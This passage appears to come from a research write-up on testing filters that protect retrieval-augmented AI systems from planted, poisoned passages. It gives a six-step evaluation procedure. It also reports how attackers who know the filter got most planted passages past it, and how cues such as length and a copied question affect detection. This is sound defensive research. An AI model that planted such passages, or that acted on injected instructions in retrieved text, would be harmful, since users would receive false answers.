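Two features of the main tests may have made them easier. Exactly one passage in ten was planted and the filter could remove only one, but a working system doesn't know how many passages an attacker has planted. The PoisonedRAG passages also stated their false claim twice, which made them about twice as long as the honest ones. Length alone can't explain the results, because the filter also worked against planted instructions that were no longer than honest passages, although those instructions contained the target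 question. A useful control would be to test the same PoisonedRAG passages with the claim stated only once.

Attackers do even better when they know which filter is in use. Their attacks had success rates of up to 35% against the attention filter, and 97.7% of their planted passages got past Kumar and Sahaym's classifier.

### A test procedure

A developer can test a filter in six steps, beginning with the one that needs no planted text.

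1. Measure clean accuracy. Run the same questions with and without the filter, with nothing planted, and choose questions that the model can't answer from memory. Count the answers that change in each direction. If the filter turns 30 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right out of 300, accuracy falls by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

2. Measure both error rates at the threshold the system will use. The honest passages should come from questions that played no part in setting it, and most of those questions should be ordinary ones that no attacker has targeted. Say whether each rate is a share of passages or of questions. The number of questions matters more than the number of passages, because several planted passages for one question tend to get through or fail together. It takes about 300 questions without a failure to be 95% confident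 that the filter fails on fewer than 1%.

3. Compare filters at the same false-removal rate. With the copied question deleted, RAGuard missed 76.3% of planted passages on Natural Questions and the perplexity filter missed all of them, but RAGuard also removed 12 times as many honest passages. With both set to remove 5% of honest passages, they missed 79.6% and 86.6%, a much smaller difference. Some defences have no score to adjust in this way, but they may have other settings to vary. Bin Munir and colleagues first reported that RobustRAG answered only 5% of HotpotQA questions correctly. When they tried other settings on 30 questions, the best one reached 66.7%, and they dropped their claim that their own filter was better at stopping attacks. Their repeat of the original setting gave 53.3%, a discrepancy that they could not explain.

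4. Report the abstention rate alongside the shares of right answers, attacker's answers and other wrong answers. These four figures should add up to 100%. Record how often the filter leaves an empty context. The meaning of an abstention also depends on the attack. In six of the 13 attacks in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker wants the system to refuse, so an abstention counts as a success for the attack.

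5. Run at least two cue controls. Delete the copied question in one and match the lengths in another, using a meaningless filler as well as a fluent one. For a filter that looks for clusters, also try a single planted passage. After each change, check that the retriever still returns the passage and that the false claim is intact, because a passage that fails either check has not beaten the filter. Report the controls that made no difference too, since they may show that the filter depends on another clue.

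6. Repeat the tests when the corpus changes. Adding a new type of document calls for at least the first two steps, because a threshold that suited the old text may remove much of the new. A new retriever or a new way of dividing documents into passages calls for all six. Kumar and Sahaym had cut their legal contracts into passages of exactly 150 words, so planted text of almost any other length stood out. When they padded it, many of the passages became longer than 150 words, and the padding created a new clue instead of removing the old one.
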